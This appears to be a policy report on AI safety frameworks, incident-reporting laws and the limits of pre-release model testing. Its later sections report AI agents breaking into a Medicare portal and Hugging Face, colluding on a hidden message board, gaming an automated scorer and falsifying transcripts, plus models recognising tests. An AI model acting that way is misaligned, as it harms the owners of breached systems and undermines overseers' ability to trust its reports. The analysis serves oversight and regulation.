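Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise but did not check whether companies keep those promises. The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, also covers what companies do in practice. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered.

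| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The risk assessment grades cover the tests that companies ran on their main models. No company had run a human uplift study on its main model. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model broadly for a period before outside testers finished their work.

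These grades are opinions, and the reviewers had to assume that the companies' own reports were truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to some of the grades, but does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

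### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put in place the safeguards that testing showed were needed. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced such binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. The company now promises only to consider a pause, on conditions that depend on its competitors.

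Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained the change to *Time* magazine by saying it would help no one if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, as the Seoul text requires. But the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold has no exception for competitors, so a pledge to pause that depends on what competitors do is weaker. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and one of its reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere.

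Kaplan's argument is hard to dismiss for a company acting alone, since a pause by one developer might only give the lead to a less careful one. The argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. It also supports a law, which could make all developers stop on the same terms.

### How a promise gains force

Legislators can make a company's promise binding most directly by writing it into law. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework but does not require developers to promise to hold back a model that stays above its risk threshold, so a developer can omit that promise and still comply. The EU Code keeps a version of the promise by allowing signatories to proceed only once they find the risk acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, so in Europe they are still committed to something close to the promise they have weakened elsewhere.

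A company can also make promises in a document that the statute does not cover. Anthropic has a compliance framework for its legal duties that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and California probably could not enforce a promise that appears only in the policy. Even for promises in the compliance framework, Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

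Consumer law offers a second way to enforce these promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies that mislead customers about something that matters to their choices. In 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by saying their messages would disappear, although recipients could easily save them. The FTC could similarly pursue a developer that advertised outside red-teaming of every major model but did not arrange it. It would have far more trouble enforcing the companies' White House promise to "work toward" sharing information, because almost any effort would satisfy it. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

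Customers can make a developer's promise binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital buying a chatbot could require the developer to red-team each new version and hand over the results, and could cancel or sue if the developer did not. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could count a good Hiroshima report in a company's favour when they buy AI. Because the claims in these reports are difficult to verify, buyers who did this would be wise to ask for the test results as well.

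Companies also respond to pressure from each other and from governments. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. This is weak evidence that peers improve each other's behaviour, because the Forum's members include most of the largest developers, which have more staff to test models and write about the results. Peer pressure can also lower standards, as when companies make their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. The evidence that government pressure works is clearer. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and both did so through their 2024 testing agreements with the American institute.

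### Trial runs or delay

Supporters of voluntary schemes see them as a way to test rules before they become law. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people said the commitments were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action. Safety frameworks are the best example. SB 53 came sixteen months after the Seoul summit, so California's legislators could read a dozen real frameworks before requiring companies to have one.

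Critics worry that promises take the place of law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Legislators who believe this have less reason to act. The evidence that this has happened is circumstantial. Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models in the three years since the first White House promises, but it might not have passed one without them either.

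The stronger criticism is that most of these schemes were poorly designed as trials. Legislators can learn from a trial only if someone records the results, and the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments companies made to it. Wang and colleagues had to piece together the results from company websites more than a year later. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require a public report, perhaps after six months. Companies in the Hiroshima scheme report regularly, but their reports still lack figures.

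The case for trials also depends on companies keeping their promises until a law replaces them. Axios concludes from the July index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative. The agenda at the New Delhi summit shifted from safety towards the spread and adoption of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Four leading developers have weakened their promises to hold back models that exceed their own thresholds, and none of the laws in California, New York and Illinois requires companies to hold such models back.

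## Who is told the results

A developer that tests a model as promised usually decides who sees the results. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, can guide a beginner through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus. The developer usually hears first, because it hired the evaluator. Who hears next depends mainly on whether the developer releases the model.

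If the company has signed the EU Code and releases the model in Europe, it must send the AI Office a model report that includes the finding. The report contains the results of each relevant evaluation, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. In California, a large developer that releases the model must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Neither duty applies if the company shelves the model. If its staff use the model internally, the company should send California's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risk from that use.

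Other governments have no right to the finding. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, California's attorney general and emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the list does not mention foreign governments.

Companies that build products on a model learn little more than the public. The EU AI Act requires developers to give these companies documentation on the model's abilities and limits, but the annex that lists the minimum contents does not include red-team results. A hospital software company, for example, would have to ask for those results in its contract. Outside researchers mostly rely on the published summaries.

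| Instrument | What the developer reports | To whom | When | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, model report | Evaluation results, samples, safeguards, outside evaluators' reports, reasons for release | AI Office; a public summary where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; from the public, sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
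| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, transparency report | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public | By release | Trade secrets and details that endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| The same three laws, internal-use summary | Catastrophic risks from a large developer's own use of its models | A state office | Every three months by default in California and Illinois | The public does not receive it |
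| SB 315, audit | A summary of the findings and a redacted report | The public; the state agency and attorney general get the redacted report | Within 30 days of receiving the report | The same kinds of detail as in transparency reports |
| Hiroshima framework | Answers to questions about testing and risk management | The public, through the OECD | When the company chooses to take part | Anything |

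The American federal framework for testing models before release is missing from the table because the government has not published it.

New York and California require transparency reports to have the same contents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither law sets a minimum length or level of detail for the summaries, so a few vague paragraphs might comply. Publication still lets outsiders notice when something is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Outsiders cannot check the internal-use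 summaries in the same way.

Answers in Hiroshima reports can be very short. In one report in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company answers only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. It does not say which incidents it studied or what it changed.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

Incident reports have much shorter deadlines than reports on tests. The New York and Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027.

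| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
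| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in any of the three states must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Reporting deadlines run from different moments. In Europe, the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, and in California when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If an engineer found convincing logs on a Monday and the company's lawyers took two weeks to agree with her, the New York report would be due that Thursday. In California,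 the company might argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers agreed.

Seventy-two hours is enough time to send a first notice but little time to investigate. New York's reporting form will cover the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. The EU Code also calls for an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

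According to CalMatters (2025), Californians cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and companies may redact what they call trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see. Starting on 1 January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but this will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

### What counts as an incident

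California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

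Illinois's four categories, as Latham & Watkins summarise them, are almost the same as California's, and New York also follows California's definitions closely. The European definition is broader. It includes any death or serious harm to health to which the model contributed, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

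If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed one patient, the developer would have ten days to report the death under the Code. In California, the developer would probably not have to report it, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody lost control of the model.

Some worrying events fit none of these definitions. In 2026 OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The company treated this as a research finding about misalignment (a model pursuing something its developer did not intend), but handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European Code does not clearly cover the wiki episode either, because it involved no security breach or measurable harm.

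*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation has long collected reports of these near misses. American pilots can report them confidentially to NASA and usually escape penalties for unintentional mistakes. Under the EU Code, a near miss may be a reason to update a model report, but it does not start the deadline for reporting an incident.

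### Dangerous results found only in testing

A dangerous test result usually does not count as a reportable incident. California's fourth category of incident excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out. If a red team designs a test to see whether a model will deceptively switch off its own monitoring, and it does, the developer does not have to file an incident report. The developer must report the same deception during an ordinary coding test if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

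The virus finding would not qualify in any of the three states, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived nobody. Officials would learn of it only through the reports on released or internally used models. A company that finds a model alarming and neither releases nor uses it generally doesn't have to report the result to anyone. The exclusion is sensible for routine tests, since developers would otherwise have to file a report every time a red team succeeded and might run fewer tests. But the warning would help competitors training similar models and governments preparing for the danger.

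### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server.

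The damage was limited. The agent accessed aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Australia learned of the breach slowly:

- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs
- 10 September: OpenAI e-mails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public
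- 11 September: staff find the e-mail during a daily check
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms the flaw and alerts the national cybersecurity centre
- 19 September: the prime minister's office learns of the breach
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it

The first notice came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. At his *Press conference* (2026), Albanese called the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. After the e-mail arrived, government staff took nine days to inform his office.

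The table shows how each instrument would have applied. The dates are calculated as if OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents.

| Instrument | Would it have required earlier notice? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August | California's emergency office |
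| RAISE Act | Not in force; probably not if it had been | 15 August | New York's new office |
| SB 315 | Not in force; probably not if it had been | 15 August | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| Hiroshima framework | No | None | None |

It is uncertain whether EU law covers the breach, because the model was internal, the victim was outside the EU and the harm was minor. California's law does not appear to cover it, since it caused no death, injury or catastrophe. The law's fourth category concerns a model deceiving its developer, and this agent got around the portal's defences instead. New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025, before the state rewrote its law. That definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A prosecutor could at least have argued that the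 definition covered this breach.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The most natural fix is a duty to notify the owner of any system that a model enters without permission, wherever the owner is, through a monitored contact. A shorter deadline for reporting to regulators would have made little difference, because no deadline was running during the 54 days between the breach and 12 August. Only faster monitoring of OpenAI's agents could have shortened that part of the delay.

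The Medicare breach was one of several late discoveries. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated "critical" but had not found or disclosed for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The company had started publishing such reports in September under its own new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). After the Hugging Face break-in, it also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

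### What a test report needs

Even a report made promptly is of little use if another expert cannot judge the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 15 of 50 hacking tasks, or 30 per cent, and that the developer treats a score of 40 per cent as dangerous.

The expert needs to know the exact model version, because a later one may behave differently. She needs to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities: which tools they gave it, how many attempts it had at each task, and how long engineers spent improving the set-up. She also needs to know whether the safeguards were on. If they were, a score of 30 per cent might mean that the model is weak, or that it refused half the tasks.

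The sample size shows how much the score could owe to chance. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n):

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.065

A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 17 to 43 per cent, so this test cannot rule out that the model is above the danger line. With 500 tasks and the same score, the interval would run from 26 to 34 per cent, and the test could rule that out.

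The expert also needs to know what access the evaluator had. An outsider who used only the finished product could not have seen the model's written reasoning, which may show that it recognised that it was being tested. For an agent, the report should also describe the record of its actions, since the final answer may not show how the agent reached it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published with the model in August 2025, meets much of this standard. It names the versions it covers and gives the number of questions in some tests, such as 108 on laboratory protocols. It also includes biological tests that outsiders ran on versions with and without safety training. METR, which had access to the model's reasoning, estimated that the length of software task the model could complete half the time was somewhere between roughly one and four and a half hours. The card is weakest on elicitation,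 where it describes prompting and supporting software only in general terms. Readers cannot tell whether engineers spent two days or two months on it, and a little more effort might have raised the scores. OpenAI accepts this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Openness and secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some results. A full transcript of the virus test could help someone grow the virus. Others could copy a working jailbreak, and published test questions can end up in training data. Details of training methods may be very valuable to competitors.

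Few of these reasons apply to the basic facts about a test. The number of tasks, the uncertainty in the results, the model version and whether the safeguards were on would not help anyone make a weapon, and would rarely reveal a valuable secret. A developer can publish them while withholding the questions and answers. Elicitation is harder to disclose, because a precise description of how engineers got the best performance from a model could help an attacker. The developer could still publish the hours spent and the kinds of tools used.

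The usual approach is tiered disclosure, which gives readers as much detail as they need and can protect. For the virus test, the public might get the basic facts and the conclusion. Vetted researchers could also see the test design and some harmless sample questions, and the regulator could see the full results and transcripts. Officials with security clearances could hold anything based on secret intelligence. The EU Code already has two of these tiers, with a full report for the AI Office and a summary for the public.

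Tiered disclosure works badly if the developer alone decides what goes in each tier. The developer may label an embarrassing result a trade secret, and outsiders cannot easily challenge a redaction they cannot read. New York requires developers to describe and justify their redactions where possible and to keep the originals for five years. Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. These rules preserve the evidence, but someone still has to request it. An independent reviewer who can read the unredacted text can tell the public whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. METR had this kind of access to some unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

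Regulators also need staff who can read the reports they receive. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, lists how to sort information about incidents among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. It adds that the state must ensure that officials get enough information on serious incidents. If an office with two analysts receives 400 reports a year, a warning about a virus could sit unread, much as OpenAI's e-mail did in Canberra.

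## How far test results can be trusted

Even a complete test report can lead an expert to the wrong conclusion, because the test itself may be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a developer could release a model without noticing a dangerous ability. These limits affect every rule that relies on testing, as do some that are much older than AI.

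### What 300 clean attempts prove

Imagine that a red team sends a model 300 requests for help with a weapon and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For any large number n of clean attempts, the bound is therefore about 3/n.

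The red team can reasonably rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, but not one just below it. At a rate of 1 per cent, 10 million such requests would produce 100,000 failures. The team cannot tell from the test whether the true number would be close to that or zero. To lower the limit to ten failures in 10 million requests, the team would need about 3 million attempts without a failure.

Attempts are often less independent than they look. If the team sent 30 prompts ten times each, and the model nearly always treats the same prompt the same way, the team has in effect made 30 attempts rather than 300. The bound is then almost 10 per cent.

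A larger sample makes test results more reliable for ordinary users, provided the test requests resemble theirs. It helps much less with a determined attacker, because the calculation assumes that later requests are drawn at random from the same pool as the test requests. An attacker studies each refusal, rewords the request and tries again, then can reuse a prompt that works or post it on a forum. A test of 300 prompts would almost certainly miss a jailbreak that turns up once in 10 million random prompts, yet that jailbreak might work nearly every time for people who copy it.

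Red-teamers search for such prompts in the same way, which makes their work valuable. But when they fail to find one, that result has no error bar. If four experts spend two weeks on a filter and cannot defeat it, nobody can calculate how well it will hold up against 400 people working for six months.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Even testers who meet the EU Code's demands on elicitation have no way to measure how much ability they failed to draw out. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques such as better prompting and access to tools. Most of them raised benchmark scores more than training with five times the compute would have, and some more than training with twenty times the compute. The survey covered techniques already known to work, so an average attempt at improvement would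 achieve less. But people keep inventing such techniques after a model's release, so a low pre-release score can become outdated even though the model has not changed.

Test questions that leak into training data usually push scores up. METR uses a set of software tasks called HCAST to measure how long a job a model can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34 per cent of the HCAST tasks, 64 in all, have public solutions, so models have almost certainly trained on them. METR's benchmark uses only some of the HCAST tasks, and it is unclear how many of the 64 are among them.

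Memorising test problems inflates some models' scores more than others'. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match a well-known public test (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

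For a regulator, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. A leaked hacking task makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A leaked list of requests that the model should refuse makes it look safer than it is, which is the worse mistake. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a similar worry about alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intended. It is hard to tell whether training made the models behave better or taught them to game the benchmarks.

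### Tests that measure something else

A well-run test can still measure something other than what its name suggests. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure qualities whose definition is disputed, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models.

A model's score on a biology test can be a poor indicator of how dangerous the model is. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 got 44 per cent right, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. These scores alone do not show that a beginner with such a model is almost as dangerous as an expert.

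The research group Active Site tested something closer to that in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 beginners several weeks to complete laboratory tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit because so few people finished. It also used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. Even so, o3's score was a very poor predictor of the beginners' results.

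### Models that notice the test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Models estimated how likely each prompt or transcript was to be a test. Their score was how often they rated a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group. Both people and models found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

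The study shows that models could recognise tests when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted and then behave differently. If a model does behave differently, the effect on a safety test can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the cases it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, 1,000 test runs will produce about two failures, and the developer will estimate a failure rate of 0.2 per cent. Running 100,000 tests would give about the same estimate and make the developer more confident in it.

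METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's recognition of tests might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Training a model to be less careful when it sees signs of a test would therefore be dangerous, apart from any effect on the accuracy of its score.

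### METR's reading of Anthropic's risk report

Because tests leave so much uncertain, developers combine the results with other evidence in a written argument that the risk is low. In October 2026, METR published a review of one such argument, the part of Anthropic's August report that covers misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

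The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and were less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

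If a developer concludes that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, it has to reassess that conclusion for each stronger model. If the next model is capable of catastrophic damage, the developer will need good evidence about its behaviour and safeguards, and METR found that evidence lacking.

The public version of the report was also more reassuring than the internal one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even the internal version is limited as evidence, because a reviewer can find gaps in a developer's reasoning but not events the developer overlooked.

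Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents but missed a fourth. The company discovered the fourth in August because it was assembling records to share with METR, an outside organisation, and came across transcripts missing from the first search. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

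Evaluators who get wider access may be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on hidden evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can base safety standards on opaque judgement.

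### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from outside systems. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked into the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, although OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

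OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a general way to get a passing score, and they expected the automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but they joined in anyway.

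Testing can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, as it did when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default, which makes its tests safer but less like a real attack.

A small test can easily miss such behaviour, even when it occurs in nine runs out of 43. If the true rate was 21 per cent, a laboratory that ran the challenge five times would have had about a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.79^5 ≈ 0.31).

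The break-in also shows that agents may pursue the score instead of the task. If the agents had fooled the scorer, OpenAI would have recorded successes on problems that had no solution. Evaluators could check for this by including a few impossible tasks, since any pass on those would reveal cheating or a faulty scorer.

The records of a test may need protection too. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. In the cases the investigators saw, the deception was aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but an auditor might rely on the same transcripts. A log is much stronger evidence if the model cannot access the software that writes it.

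Most evaluators also test one agent at a time. On the message board, agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The investigators believe the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with much more time. A low score for one agent is therefore weak evidence about what a thousand could do together.

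### Detecting an ability and ruling one out

A single success can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, and the evaluators confirm that it neither cheated nor remembered the solution, a regulator does not need more runs before requiring safeguards. Better elicitation might later show that the model can do more, but it would not overturn the finding. Rules that impose duties when a test reveals a dangerous ability therefore rest on fairly reliable evidence.

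Proving that an ability is absent is much harder, and usable tests for this are running out. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. The model already scored close to the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had far more access when it reviewed the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

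METR's own tests have the same weakness. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the test.

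Some of the most useful evidence arrives only after release. When METR (2026) agreed in March that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, it added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether a new model may be released has no such record. At that point, a test that finds no dangerous ability shows only that the testers did not find one with the tools and time they had. A law that treats this result as proof of safety gives developers credit for a search that may have been too short.

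## Where the rules overlap, conflict and leave gaps

Most rules on testing call for similar work from developers, so a company that releases one model in several places can reuse much of that work. Timing, secrecy and access for foreign governments cause more trouble.

A hypothetical American company had $2 billion in revenue in 2027 and has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The model is very good at hacking. The company plans to release it on 15 March 2028 in the EU, California, New York, Illinois, the UK and South Korea. It has signed the EU Code and takes part in the voluntary American and British tests. This example assumes that the law has not changed since December 2026, except that duties already scheduled to start later do so on their planned dates.

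### One release, step by step

The model exceeds the compute thresholds in the EU, the three states and South Korea, while the UK has none. If training took 120 days at a steady pace, the model passed the EU threshold on day 10 and the one used by the states and South Korea on day 100. Some duties began earlier because the company knew how large the run would be. It had two weeks after learning this to notify the European Commission, and it counted as a frontier developer in California from the first day of training.

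| Date | Step | What the company can reuse | What is extra or collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2027 | Notifies the European Commission; keeps its New York filing current | Very little | The two authorities want different facts |
| Autumn 2027 | Updates its safety framework | One text could serve the EU and the three states | The states can enforce what the company publishes |
| November to January | Tests the model and its safeguards, with outside evaluators | Results on cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control | Only the EU names manipulation as a risk to assess |
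| 31 January 2028 | Gives US agencies access for 30 days | Perhaps nothing, if the results are classified | Other testers may have to wait |
| February | Gives the UK AI Security Institute access | The institute's findings, if it agrees | Washington may object |
| 1 March | Gives "trusted partners" access | One system card for all three states | Public reports fall due two weeks before the launch |
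| 15 March | Releases the model | Test results, for the EU's AI Office and South Korea's science ministry | The AI Office also wants samples and reasons for the release |
| Afterwards | Summarises internal risks, reports incidents, hires an Illinois auditor | Nearly the same summary for each state | Incident deadlines differ; only Illinois requires the audit |

The rules overlap most on testing. If the company runs its cyber tests to the Code's standard, with strong elicitation and outside evaluators, it can use the results in every report. Tests that satisfy its framework in California might not satisfy the Code, so the company would spend the least by testing once, to the strictest standard.

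The documents required by the American laws also overlap. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer publish its transparency report as part of a system card, and the same card could serve in New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. New York adds a filing requirement of its own. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless it has paid a fee and filed a current statement of its ownership and contacts, which it must renew at least every two years. New York's regulator, unlike California's, can also add reporting requirements through regulation, so the laws may diverge.

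The company has one good reason to keep separate European and American frameworks. If it copied its European promises into the American one, California's attorney general could probably enforce those about catastrophic risk.

### Where timing and secrecy collide

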